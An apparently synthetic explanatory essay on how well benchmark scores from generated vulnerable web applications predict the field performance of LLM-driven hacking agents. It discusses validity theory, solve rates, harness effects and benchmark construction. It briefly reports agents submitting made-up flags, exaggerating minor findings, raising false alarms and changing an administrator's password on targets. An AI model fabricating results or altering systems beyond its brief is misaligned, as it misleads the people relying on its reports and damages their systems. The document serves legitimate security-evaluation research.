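# Do tests on generated applications predict how autonomous hacking agents perform in the field?

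## What these evaluations measure, and what a real engagement asks for

A penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's computer systems. The organisation pays for it to find security flaws before a criminal does. For most of the field's history, human specialists did this work with scanning tools. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have been building programs that do parts of it unaided, with a large language model choosing each step. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found two papers on such programs from 2023 and 37 from 2025.

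Most published scores for hacking agents come from practice targets, which are applications built, generated or reconstructed so that agents can attack them safely. People who buy, regulate or worry about these agents want to know what they would do to a real company. A practice score helps answer that only to the extent that attacking a practice target resembles attacking a real company, and the two differ in several ways that the score doesn't reflect.

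### One run, from address to score

ProjectDiscovery, a security company, has described testing its own product, Neo, on 60 deliberately vulnerable web applications. For each application, Neo received a one-line instruction to complete the challenge at a given web address. It had no source code, system diagram or hint about the flaw. Security testers call this a black-box test because the attacker sees only what any outsider could see. In a white-box test, the attacker also reads the source code.

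The agent then works in a loop. *CyberEvolver* (2026) sets out a deliberately minimal version, in which the language model reads the instruction and writes a short rationale and a single command. Ordinary software runs the command on an isolated machine and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads it and writes another command. Early commands usually map the application, and later ones probe for a weakness and try to exploit it. The loop stops when the model submits the right answer or runs out of steps.

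The right answer is a flag, a secret string that the test's builders put where only a successful attack should reach it. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing flaws, describes offensive success as "self-certifying" because holding the flag proves the attack, so nobody needs to read an argument about it. ProjectDiscovery generated a new random flag for every build and compared each submission with the exact value, which caught three or four flags that models had made up. With up to $20 to spend per application, Neo recovered 51 of the 60 flags, a solve rate (the share of targets on which the agent met the success condition) of 85%. ProjectDiscovery sells Neo and did the marking itself.

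All-or-nothing marking gives no credit for partial progress. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues, 2025) includes milestones in its 33 tasks to measure that progress. An agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 21% of the tasks and completed an average of 39% of the intermediate steps in those it failed.

The 85%, like any solve rate, also belongs to an agent, which is a language model together with its harness. The model takes in text and puts out text. The harness (some writers say scaffold) is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory, the limits on turns and money, and the rule for when to stop. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, solved 33 of the 60 applications inside Neo. Pensar's *Introducing Apex* (2026) reports that the same model solved 21 of the same 60 inside Pensar's own harness. ProjectDiscovery had also repaired some of the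 applications and set a different budget, so the gap of 12 is a poor measure of either product. It is still a good reason to distrust any claim that Haiku itself solves a particular share.

The number of attempts matters about as much. Neo's 51 solves combine results from four models. ProjectDiscovery ran the cheapest first and passed each failure to a stronger one, so the hardest applications got four tries. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* is more open about repetition. On three of its ten challenges, the agents found the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs, and the two companies counted those challenges as solved because four or five runs would probably find the flag. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Five runs raise a 30% chance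 to 83% and a 60% chance to 99%. Repetition did not help with the tenth challenge, which no run solved. The many-attempt figure is the right one for an attacker who can retry freely, but a customer who buys a single test should look at the single-attempt figure.

### Kinds of target, from artificial to live

Generated applications are at the artificial end. A program or a language model writes all or most of the application, with flaws planted or expected in it. *VAST* (Wan, 2026) describes a compiler that turns records of known flaws into small running web services, 1,387 of them from 81 basic configurations. The agent starts with an address and the login of a low-privilege user, and the server checks whether the attack worked, regardless of what the agent reports. Wan works at Scantist, a security company. RedPick's catalogue of benchmarks also lists three AI-generated applications from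 ProjectDiscovery, with 74 flaws in total. Their names suggest a bank, a medical portal and a claims system.

The next group of evaluations uses applications that people build by hand for the purpose. The best known are the 104 challenges of XBOW, a company that sells an autonomous penetration tester. Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, explains that XBOW commissioned them from several testing firms, gave the firms a list of flaw types to cover and left the design to them. RedPick's *XBOW CTF Lab* counts 45 as easy, 51 as medium and 8 as hard. In 2024, XBOW also hired five professional testers and gave them 40 hours. The most senior solved 85%, the same share as XBOW's own agent, which took 28 minutes. The set no longer separates good agents from very good ones. RedPick reports solving all 104 in March 2026, and ProjectDiscovery calls the set "largely saturated". Access to source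 code also appears to help. The makers of Shannon, another agent, report solving 100 of 104 in white-box mode, against earlier black-box results of around 85%, though they used a cleaned-up version of the challenges.

Pensar built Argus, a benchmark of 60 applications, partly because it was dissatisfied with XBOW's. It complains that 70% of the older set runs on PHP, a language it says few new web applications use. In Argus, 7% of the applications run on PHP, two fifths run on Node.js, and a quarter consist of several services. Pensar rates 2 as easy, 27 as medium and 31 as hard. Eight require the agent to chain between three and seven flaws, some have active defences, and some contain decoy flags. Pensar, like XBOW, sells an agent and released its benchmark with that agent's scores.

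Tests that reproduce publicly known vulnerabilities are closer to the field, because both the software and its flaws are real. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) reproduces 40 flaws from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. All 40 were in free, open-source web applications, became public within a six-week period in 2024, and had a severity of at least 9 out of 10. The agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight outcomes, such as reading the server's files, logging in as administrator or knocking the site offline. It gets the public description of the flaw in the "one-day" setting but not in the "zero-day" setting. Any route counts, and in one task an agent ignored the flaw described in its instructions and got in through an easier one in the login form. In 2025, agents running on GPT-4o exploited up to 13% of the flaws. *CyberEvolver* lists 90% for OpenAI's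 GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That figure comes from OpenAI's own report, covers 34 of the 40 tasks, and is based on an early version of the benchmark whose scoring later needed correction.

Other benchmarks use real open-source projects and score the agent against a list of known flaws. *AgentXploit* (2026) has 72 such cases in 12 projects. All are white-box, meaning the agent can read the whole repository, but it is not told where the flaw is. A separate program checks whether its attack has the expected effect. Ethiack, a security company, compares an agent's written findings, rather than the outcomes of its attacks, with 108 flaws that experts had marked in three open-source applications.

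Simulated networks, such as OpenAI's cyber ranges, add more machines, so breaking into one is only the first step. According to XBOW (2025), OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 could not solve any of its range scenarios without help. XBOW replied that a platform like its own could provide that help.

The tests furthest from generated applications target live organisations. Some organisations run bug bounties, in which they invite outsiders to attack their systems under published rules and pay for valid findings. XBOW entered its agent in these programmes after testing it on benchmarks and open-source projects, and the companies decided which of its reports were valid.

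### What a professional engagement involves

An engagement is a commissioned test. Before it begins, the client and tester agree in writing on which systems are in scope, the dates of the test, which techniques are forbidden and whom to call if something breaks. The tester then starts discovery. He et al. divide the technical work into reconnaissance, scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a machine) and lateral movement (reaching further machines from it). The client may have handed over one application or several hundred addresses, and there may be no flaw to find.

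The tester then validates each suspected flaw by reproducing it, ruling out harmless behaviour and showing the consequence without causing it in full. An owner can make this easier by planting a secret value in the application for the tester to retrieve, which serves as a flag on a real system. XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* explains how to do this. Confirmed flaws get a severity rating, commonly on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale up to 10 that combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw with how much damage would follow. Organisations use the rating to decide what to repair first. The last stage is a report, which must be detailed enough for an engineer who was not there to reproduce the problem and fix it.

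A flag tests the exploitation in the middle of this, and some of the discovery. It leaves out a good deal that clients pay for:

- Finding the other flaws. A flag run ends at the first success, while a client wants to hear about every serious weakness. One of Ethiack's three applications is an XBOW challenge, and its experts marked 20 flaws in it. An agent that takes the flag by one route and misses the rest gets full marks.
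- Keeping quiet about flaws that do not exist. OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, scores scanning tools on four outcomes: real flaws reported, real flaws missed, false alarms raised and false alarms correctly ignored. A solve rate covers the first two. ZeroPath, which sells code-scanning software, took 25 of XBOW's challenges and gave each a patched twin, so that a tool which reports the bug in the repaired copy loses credit.
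- Working without a finish line. The instruction in a flag test tells the agent that a way in exists, and the flag tells it when to stop. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that agents without such a signal report more false positives, exaggerate minor findings and struggle to tell meaningful access from noise.
- Judging what matters. Real incidents inspired the ten challenges in that test, and for the solved ones with a recorded bounty, the original finders had earned between $2,000 and $27,500. Each counts as one solve.
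- Doing no harm. Two of CVE-Bench's eight winning outcomes are taking the site offline and altering as much of its database as possible, and few clients would permit either on a system their customers use. ProjectDiscovery found that about 9 of the 60 Argus applications were no longer in a fit state for a second test after one run, for instance because the agent had changed an administrator's password. On a practice target that costs a reset.
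- Writing the report. Some benchmark designers do ask for one. The agent prompt in *ATOBench* (2026) combines the roles of reconnaissance analyst, business-logic tester, proof validator and report writer. In a plain flag test the only thing the agent hands in is a string.

### Why testers use proxies anyway

A proxy benchmark is a fixed set of artificial targets whose score stands in for performance on real ones. The case for using one is strong, partly for legal reasons. Attacking a system without its owner's permission is a crime in most countries, and permission covers only one system for one period. Researchers are unlikely to get permission to run eight models five times each against a working hospital. Testing in a container is also safer, because a misbehaving agent can't harm anything outside unless it escapes.

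Cost also favors practice targets. Zhu and colleagues needed between 5 and 24 hours of skilled work to set up each vulnerability, but running an agent through all 40 then cost less than $100. XBOW's human comparison took five professionals 40 hours each. Cheap runs make repetition possible, and the builders can reset a practice target to exactly the same state before every run, so a difference between two scores reflects the agents or luck, not a change made by a client's engineers.

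Practice targets also have known flaws. When an agent finds nothing on a live system, no one can tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none to find. ProjectDiscovery runs a working attack against every Argus application before each evaluation. If that attack fails, the test is at fault rather than the agent.

The last attraction is novelty. A language model may have read the published solution to a public exercise during training, in which case its success demonstrates recall. XBOW (2024) first tried its agent on 543 public training exercises, where it passed 75%. XBOW then tested it on the 104 new challenges to rule out recycled solutions, and it solved 85%. But XBOW later published the challenges so that others could use them, which means newer models may have trained on them. Waisman asked model developers to keep the set out of their training data, and XBOW put a marker string in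 the files to help them do so. Generated targets partly avoid this problem because a program can vary them at will. VAST changes surface details of its services at every reset, though Wan claims only that this mitigates exposure and has not measured whether any model had memorised the underlying tasks.

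## What it would mean for a test score to predict field performance

Practice targets are cheap, legal and safe to attack, but a good score on them may not predict good results against a real company. Psychologists studied the general form of this problem decades ago, because they also give people artificial tasks to predict something else.

### Kinds of validity

An employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still give them a block test if people who do well on it tend to do the job well. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses this example to explain predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts a later outcome measured separately. To find it, a tester scores a group of people, later measures the same people on the outcome that matters (the criterion), and computes the correlation between the two.

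For hacking agents, the criterion is field performance, meaning valid, in-scope findings that matter to a system's owner, counted together with misses, false reports, cost and harm. A study of predictive validity would score several agents on a benchmark, send the same agents against real systems, and compare the results. XBOW's agent did well on practice targets and then entered bug bounties, but results from one agent can't show whether benchmark scores correlate with field performance.

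*RehearsalBench* (2026) made this kind of check in another field, forecasting the effects of changes inside companies. It compared how 12 language models ranked on the benchmark with how they ranked on real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.92 and leaves out the uncertainty in the benchmark scores, so the data are also consistent with a much weaker correlation. No comparable study of hacking agents appears to exist.

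Construct validity concerns whether a score reflects the attribute it is meant to measure. Testers can't observe "hacking ability" directly, so they infer it from solved targets. But a high solve rate could also come from remembering published solutions or being good at guessing where challenge authors hide flags. Cronbach and Meehl propose working out what else should be true under each explanation, then checking whether it is. For example, if a questionnaire measures anxiety, its scores should rise with other signs of anxiety and have little to do with social class. Similarly, a solve rate that measures skill rather than recall should not fall much when the tester changes names and layouts unrelated to the flaw.

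A buyer who only wants a forecast still needs some idea of what the test measures, because the buyer's network is new to the agent and no past correlation covers it exactly. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about counsellors, who have to predict behaviour in situations that no study has covered.

The same paper defines content validity, which a test has when its items are a proper sample of the domain the tester cares about. AI benchmarks often lack it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. In 27%, the builders drew at least some items from whatever was easy to get. Only 31.2% compared results with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. The builders of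 hacking benchmarks are therefore not unusually careless, since the builders of other AI benchmarks rarely make these checks either.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for systems and conditions other than those tested. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, contrast it with internal validity, which an experiment has if the treatment caused the difference observed in that instance. They think statistics can settle internal validity but not external validity, because generalising means extrapolating beyond the sample and guessing which differences matter. Their working assumption is that similar situations tend to follow similar laws, which is a reason to make practice targets resemble real ones. They also defend artificial experiments, since physics and chemistry advanced without much concern for representativeness. *Principles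 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is stricter about AI studies, holding that a finding doesn't carry over to settings with substantially different oversight, incentives or risk without further evidence. A customer's live system differs from a disposable container in at least oversight and risk.

The criterion can be flawed too. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they doubt that such a rating is a better measure than the test it was meant to validate. Field results for hacking agents have a milder form of this problem. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Controlled to the Wild* that nobody can list every flaw in a realistic target beforehand, so a scorer may mark a real flaw as a false alarm. Most of these researchers work at Ethiack, which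 sells security testing.

Some evaluators respond by leaving out the criterion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) omits the comparison with an outside standard because no accepted standard exists for the behaviours it covers. That is reasonable for a vague construct, but much less so for security flaws. Engineers can test whether a reported flaw is reproducible, so a count of confirmed findings can serve as a criterion even if it is imperfect.

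A test can also become a better measure than the criterion first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt, and now they trust the thermometer over the hand. A generated benchmark could conceivably become a better measure of hacking skill than bounty payments. But people came to rely on thermometers after years of regular results, such as stable melting points, and hacking benchmarks don't have a comparable record yet.

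### Four claims a score might support

Suppose a vendor reports that its agent solves 85% of a set of generated applications. A reader might take the number as evidence for any of four claims:

- Level: the agent will succeed against about 85% of comparable flaws in a real organisation.
- Ranking: the agent will do better in the field than one that scored 70%.
- Trend: if last year's version scored 50%, agents have improved in the field by a similar amount.
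- Bound: the agent can do at least this much, or (after a low score) no more than this.

A benchmark can rank agents correctly even when its scores are far from their success rates in the field. Three agents that score 90%, 80% and 70% in the test might manage 30%, 20% and 10% in the field. He and colleagues conclude that tests built around flags tend to overestimate real-world capability. If the overestimate is about the same for every agent, a buyer can still use the ranking. Scores can also be accurate to within two points and still give the wrong ranking, as when two agents score 80% and 78% in the test but 78% and 80% in the field.

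Evidence from outside security suggests that changing the test material often affects models' rankings less than their absolute scores. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) reports this pattern for changes in the mix of test data. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of library-cataloguing tasks, is closer to generated applications. Its ranking of an early panel of models correlated at 0.88 and 0.78 with the rankings from two natural collections. But sorting books by subject involves no adversary and no long chain of dependent steps, so these figures are encouraging only in a general way.

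A stable ranking also doesn't establish the level of performance. In *K-Bench* (2026), three language models, at least one of which was also being tested, judged nine models' work on scientific requests. The judges ranked 1,602 runs in nearly the same order, but two models averaged at least 8 by two judges' scores and none did by the third's. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the broader point that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still cover its subject badly.

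Test scores can rank agents correctly at any one date and still get the trend over time wrong. He et al. note that developers now use flag challenges to train agents as well as to test them. If that training teaches habits that suit flag challenges, scores will rise with every release while field results stay flat. The trend can also be right when the ranking is wrong. Every 2026 agent might beat every 2024 agent both in tests and in the field, even though the benchmark misorders agents from the same year.

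Treating a test score as a lower or upper bound on field success requires further assumptions. A genuine solve proves that the agent can exploit that kind of flaw under those conditions. It supports a lower bound only if real targets are no harder, and real organisations often have defenders, filters and monitoring that practice targets lack. An upper bound is even harder to justify. An agent may fail a test because its harness draws out less than the model can do, a shortfall researchers call the elicitation gap. XBOW made this argument about GPT-5's failure on OpenAI's simulated networks. Real targets can also be easier than test targets, since some organisations run old, unpatched software.

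The claim that matters depends on the reader. A buyer choosing between two products needs to know how they rank in the field. A client who receives a clean report needs to know the agent's level of field performance, because that determines how much it probably missed. A regulator who wants to know that a model is not dangerous needs an upper bound on its field performance, which is the claim that proxy scores support least well.

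How agents rank can depend on whether repeated runs are scored separately or together, and Conde and colleagues recommend doing both. Suppose one agent finds the same ten flaws in every run and another finds seven new ones each time. The first agent scores higher on any single run, but after three runs the second has found 21 different flaws and the first only ten.

### The score as a sum

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, treats a score as a sum of parts and estimates how much each part varies. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, apply it to AI leaderboards. For a model running in a harness against a set of targets, a simple version is:

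*S* = *μ* + *M* + *H* + *T* + *MH* + *MT* + *e*

Here *μ* is the overall mean. *M* is how much better or worse than average the model does across all conditions, *H* is the same for the harness, and *T* reflects how easy the targets are. *MH*, the model-by-harness interaction, is the extra gain or loss from using this model in this harness. *MT*, the model-by-target interaction, is positive if these targets suit this model more than they suit other models. The last term, *e*, is noise.

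Now compare models A and B in the same harness on the same targets. The mean, the harness effect and the target effect are identical for both, so they cancel. Leaving noise aside, A's lead is

*D* = (*M*<sub>A</sub> − *M*<sub>B</sub>) + (*MH*<sub>A</sub> − *MH*<sub>B</sub>) + (*MT*<sub>A</sub> − *MT*<sub>B</sub>)

The first bracket is the same in the test and the field because the models are the same, so only the interaction brackets can change. If Δ is the total change in them, the lead in the field is *D* + Δ. The models change places (a rank reversal) exactly when Δ has the opposite sign to *D* and is larger in absolute value.

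Suppose agent A scores 80% in the test and agent B scores 70%. If real targets are harder by 40 points for both, the field results are 40% and 30%, so A is still ahead even though the test overstated both scores. If A loses another 12 points because the test targets suited it, the results are 28% and 30%, and B leads. Campbell and Stanley reach the same conclusion about experiments in schools. A school's character does not harm the comparison if it raises both groups' results equally. The comparison can mislead when the school interacts with the treatment, making it more effective than it would be elsewhere.

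Evidence that generated applications are easier than real ones weakens the claim that test scores predict agents' level of performance in the field, but not the claim that they predict how agents will rank. Challenging the ranking requires evidence that the difference in difficulty is larger for some agents than for others.

The type of harness can have a small average effect on test scores even when it changes individual models' scores a lot. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that harness type explained only 0.5% of the variation in scores on four general safety tests, yet one harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions.

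The sum above is a simplification. Commercial products come with their own harnesses, so *H* doesn't cancel when products are compared, and the winner may just have the better harness. The sum also has no term for who ran the test. Hardy and colleagues found that the contributor of a model explained about 9% of the variation in leaderboard scores, more than its architecture did. They caution that this grouping mixes several things, including documentation and undisclosed differences in training. The finding is still relevant here because so many vendors grade their own agents.

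The sum also omits a three-way interaction, in which a model does unusually well only with one harness on one kind of target. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which breaks benchmark scores down in a similar way, explains that the highest-order interaction can't be separated from noise with one run per combination, so it uses three. If two hacking agents swap ranks between two single-run tests, nobody can tell from the data whether the reversal is real or luck.

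### When the mix of flaws changes

The most ordinary source of a model-by-target interaction is the mix of flaws. Take two broad classes. In an injection flaw, the application treats text from an attacker as a command. In an access-control flaw, it lets a user see or do something that should be open only to somebody else. Suppose two hypothetical agents have these solve rates:

| | Injection flaws | Access-control flaws | Score on an 80/20 mix | Score on a 30/70 mix |
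|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 48% |
| Agent B | 70% | 60% | 68% | 63% |

On a benchmark where 80% of the flaws are injection flaws, A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78, and B scores 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68. If only 30% of the flaws at a real company are injection flaws, the same arithmetic gives 48 for A and 63 for B. A's lead of 10 points has become a deficit of 15, although neither agent has changed, so Δ is −25, which easily meets the condition for a reversal.

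More generally, if injection flaws make up a share *w* of the total, A's lead in points is 20*w* − 30(1 − *w*), or 50*w* − 30. A leads only when *w* is above 60%. A buyer who knew only that the company's share was between 50% and 70% couldn't tell which agent to choose.

If a benchmark publishes results by class of flaw, readers can weight them by the mix they expect in the field. This takes little work and improves on the overall score, but readers can't do it if the benchmark's builders publish only a total.

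Predicting field performance this way assumes that each agent's success rate within a class stays the same from test to field. But flaws in the same class can differ. Suppose real injection flaws sit behind input filters that stop the textbook attacks A relies on. A's rate on them falls from 90% to 40%, while B's falls from 70% to 60%. Then even on the original 80/20 mix, A scores 38% and B scores 60%. Bean and colleagues give a parallel from mathematics. Exam questions written for students without calculators use convenient numbers, so a model's success on them wouldn't predict its success with the large numbers that language models find hard.

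Reweighting also fails if the benchmark contains no flaws of some class, because there is no success rate to weight. Campbell and Stanley say no calculation can justify this kind of extrapolation. If an attack chains several flaws, the success rates on the individual flaws won't give the rate for the chain. The mix of flaws in the field is also uncertain, since the record of known flaws depends partly on what people were looking for.

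Correcting the mix of flaws can make the total score less certain if it gives more weight to a class with few applications. In a benchmark of 60 applications with an 80/20 split, only 12 have access-control flaws. If A's true rate on them is 30%, the standard error of its measured rate is about 13 points. That adds fewer than 3 points of uncertainty to the total when access-control flaws have a weight of 20%, but about 9 when they have a weight of 70%. The corrected score is probably still worth having, because it measures the right thing, though less precisely.

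### Saturated tests and a narrow field of agents

A benchmark is saturated when the agents being compared solve nearly all of it. It can then hardly rank them, even if it ranked earlier agents well.

Suppose two agents have true solve rates of 97% and 99% on a set of 104 challenges. The weaker one fails three times as often, which could matter a good deal to a client, but on average it solves only about two fewer challenges. If the challenges are independent and equally hard, the weaker agent will tie with or beat the stronger one about one time in five.

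Harder targets would separate the two agents. Adding and subtracting percentage points breaks down near 100%, so it is better to use odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which are about 32 to 1 and 99 to 1 for these agents. If a harder set of 104 challenges divided both odds by 20, making it equally harder for both agents, their solve rates would be 62% and 83%, and the chance that the weaker agent ties or wins would drop below one in a thousand. The two-point gap on the easy test would become a 21-point gap on the hard one. Similar scores on a saturated benchmark therefore don't show that the leading agents are practically equal.

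Even a test with many items can fail to distinguish models with similar scores. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that its 899-item general-knowledge benchmark can't distinguish models whose scores differ by less than about 2 points. Most hacking benchmarks have far fewer targets.

Bunched scores also weaken the measured correlation with field performance. If half the variation in a set of scores is luck, their correlation with even a perfect measure of field performance will not, on average, exceed the square root of one half, or about 0.71. A weak correlation among a few top agents might therefore reflect a saturated test, even if the test measures the right skill. And if the agents differ widely in quality, a strong correlation may be little help in comparing the best ones. If a study included agents from 2023 to 2026, the old ones would come last in the field and on almost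 any technical test, but a buyer is choosing among the current leaders. *RehearsalBench* showed a mild form of this problem. The same models led and trailed on the benchmark and on real changes, but the model ranked second on the benchmark came fifth on real changes because the scores in the middle were so close.

The best theoretical argument for trusting proxies is that one general ability may underlie success on all of them. A model that reasons well, keeps track of long tasks and recovers from errors should do better on both generated and real applications. If so, *M* would be large in the sum and the interactions small, and changing the target would rarely reverse the order of two models. Practice targets also wouldn't need to look much like real companies.

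Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks, none involving hacking, from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Of six possible structures, they chose one with a general factor shared by all the benchmarks and a separate factor for each. The general factor is some evidence that a model's score on one test can help predict its performance on another. The separate factors are model-by-target interactions, meaning that a model can do better or worse on a particular benchmark than its general ability would predict. Hardy and colleagues also found that gains from scale on one benchmark can accompany losses on another.

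Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied results from the same leaderboard and argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. When he modelled size separately, that factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted unseen benchmarks better than existing size-based methods did. If he is right, the general factor mainly separates large models from small ones. It would help much less with a choice between several large models from leading companies, whose order depends more on the specific factors.

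Comparing benchmarks with one another can't show how far general ability extends. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compares its estimates of model quality with four outside benchmarks, which is a sensible check that they measure something in common. But hacking benchmarks share much besides hacking: a guaranteed flaw, a small application, a clear end point and no defenders. Agents could rank very similarly across ten such benchmarks because some agents are better at that kind of exercise.

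## How vulnerable applications are generated, and how they differ from real ones

Hacking benchmarks are so similar partly because their builders all need an application that runs, contains a flaw and lets a program confirm a successful attack. Language models can now produce such an application in a couple of hours for a few dollars, but the procedure favours small applications and flaws that a script can check.

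### Building one application

*AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of the procedure, which it automates from start to finish. The system generates programming tasks, has language models complete them, and runs fixed attacks on the resulting code. A high score therefore means that a model writes secure software, not that it is good at hacking. A hacking benchmark needs the same components, though, and its builder could keep a flawed application and give its address to an agent. One of the researchers also works at Snyk, which sells code-scanning software.

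A controlling model (GPT-5 in the main experiment) first creates a scenario. It receives the names of existing scenarios, some example flaws, and the number of endpoints wanted. An endpoint is an address at which the application accepts one kind of request. The prompt encourages services that would be easy to attack if built carelessly, and the results include a game leaderboard, a mail-merge preview and a budget ledger. The model then writes a detailed specification.

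Next, four models each write an application to that specification, and the controlling model writes tests of normal behaviour. When an application fails a test, the fault could be in the application or the test. The controlling model therefore first repairs the applications from their error logs without seeing the tests, so that it can't tailor the code to a faulty test. It then compares results across all the applications to decide whether a remaining failure comes from the test or the code. If no application eventually passes every test, the system discards the scenario.

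The controlling model now looks for weaknesses in the working applications and writes an attack for each. After trying an attack on one application, it makes a second version, patching the flaw if it was there and adding it if it wasn't. It works from a plain description of the flaw, without access to the attack. The system keeps the attack only if it succeeds on the flawed version and fails on the patched one. It stops after five failed rounds of repair, and discards an average of 1.4 attacks per scenario.

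A finished task costs about $3.90 to generate, and checking it takes a person 15 minutes, compared with three hours to build one by hand. The builder may not have to plant a flaw, because models often write vulnerable code without being asked to. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best on the 40 new scenarios that von Arx and colleagues generated. Its code worked 83% of the time, but it both worked and survived every attack only 36% of the time.

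VAST, Wan's compiler, starts from recorded flaws instead. Its source pool holds 37,990 records, nearly all of them public security advisories, along with 334 ready-made vulnerable environments and XBOW's 104 challenges. Wan selected 109 flaws from this pool, 68 of them from XBOW, so most of the benchmark comes from an older set of practice targets. Wan favoured flaws that a server can verify and that can still be exploited when the compiler adds steps before them. Cross-site scripting in the browser, where an attacker's code runs on another user's page, was excluded because a server can't easily confirm it.

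The compiler then adds the extra steps. In the harder versions, an agent must create a balanced business record, then open, amend and finalise a draft before it can reach the flaw. A mistake voids the draft. Finally, VAST changes surface details at every reset.

### What the checks prove

VAST puts every target through four checks. An ordinary user must be able to work normally without seeing anything secret. A reference attack must succeed, and attempts that skip a required step must fail. Turning on the patch must stop the reference attack without breaking ordinary use.

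All 1,597 targets in an earlier version of VAST passed. Wan then read the code of 12 recently added configurations line by line and withdrew seven. One was described as involving Kerberos, a network login system, but contained no Kerberos software. Another issued a receipt for taking over a machine when the agent's text matched a certain string, even though no command had run. An agent that solved these would have earned credit for a skill it never used. Wan kept the other five only as simplified models. One uses two services on the same machine to imitate a trust relationship between machines.

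Seven out of 12 is probably worse than the rate in the rest of the benchmark, because those 12 were attempts to imitate elaborate infrastructure. But the other 76 configurations weren't read the same way. Wan checked them with the four tests and a program that looks for the expected library calls, and one of the withdrawn configurations had contained such a call. The patch check also shows only that the patch blocks one attack, so another route to the same flaw may remain open.

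Von Arx and colleagues had a better basis for comparison, because security experts had already written tests and attacks for the 28 scenarios in an older benchmark, BaxBench. The researchers generated new tests for the same scenarios and ran both sets on the same code. The models ranked in the same order on both. The two sets of functional tests agreed on 80.9% of the applications, and some of the disagreements came from errors in the experts' tests. The researchers also read all 71 generated attacks and found only one unsound.

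The generated attacks nevertheless marked more than twice as many applications insecure as the experts' attacks did. The researchers attribute this mainly to broader coverage, which is plausible given how few of the attacks were unsound. Still, the share of code that counts as secure depends heavily on who wrote the attacks, even when the ranking doesn't. The agreement on ranking shows that a program can replace an expert in writing this kind of test, but both benchmarks are artificial, and neither has been compared with attacks on live systems.

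None of these checks measures how common a flaw is in real applications, so a generated banking application could run perfectly and pass them all while containing a flaw that no real bank's application has had for ten years.

### Many targets, fewer tasks

Of VAST's 1,387 targets, 1,028 are variants that differ from a base version only in their random details. Wan doesn't count a change of business setting as a new kind of flaw. The configurations also overlap, since 11 of the 26 groups of targets that chain two flaws use the same trick. The first flaw leaks a key, which the attacker then uses to sign a request.

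Counting variants as separate tasks makes a score look more precise than it is. If all 1,387 results were independent, a solve rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If an agent instead solves either every variant of a configuration or none of them, there are effectively only 81 independent results, one per configuration, and the standard error is about 5.6 points. The true standard error is probably somewhere in between, since agents can also fail by bad luck.

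The added workflow creates another kind of overlap. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved the plain versions of seven out of nine flaws, but none of the versions with the full workflow. Wan then tested three models on ten flaw types at three levels of difficulty, for 90 runs with each kind of prompt. The models succeeded in 12 runs without help, 14 with a general hint, and 76 with a guide that explained the steps of the workflow without revealing any secrets.

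One guide helped with so many different flaws because all ten targets run on the same workflow software. Much of the difficulty came from working out a protocol that the compiler had invented, and an agent trained on a few of these targets might apply that knowledge to the rest. Real companies also have awkward multi-step processes, but each has its own. Wan doesn't claim that these workflows occur alongside these flaws in real software.

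### Which flaws the applications contain

Benchmark builders choose which flaws to plant, but coding models also introduce flaws that nobody planned. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* counts these unplanned flaws in 28 applications, which the company Theori scanned with Xint, its automated security tester. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote 27 small applications, each either a URL shortener built from a careful specification or a message board requested in one sentence. The last was a large content-management system that an AI had rewritten from an older PHP product to make it more secure.

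The scans produced 8,827 detections. Xint merged duplicates to get 513 distinct findings, and further checking reduced these to 434. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that Theori built proof-of-concept exploits to confirm the findings, but Xint states in its caveats that reviewers checked them against the source code and did not run them as live exploits. Xint also puts the share removed at about 4% in both groups, yet the count for the small applications falls by a quarter, from 260 to 196, so the totals are best read as a rough guide.

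Theori expected many injection flaws but found few, because the models used safe database methods without being told to. Resource exhaustion, where an attacker can overload the server or run up its bill, was the largest category at 21% of findings. These overall figures combine the small applications and the rewrite, whose results differ greatly. The table shows both alongside VAST's 109 flaws, though the categories match only approximately.

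| | Injection | Access control | Resource exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAST, planted flaws (Wan) | 31% | 23% | no category |
| 27 small AI-written applications (Xint) | 2% | 11% | 36% |
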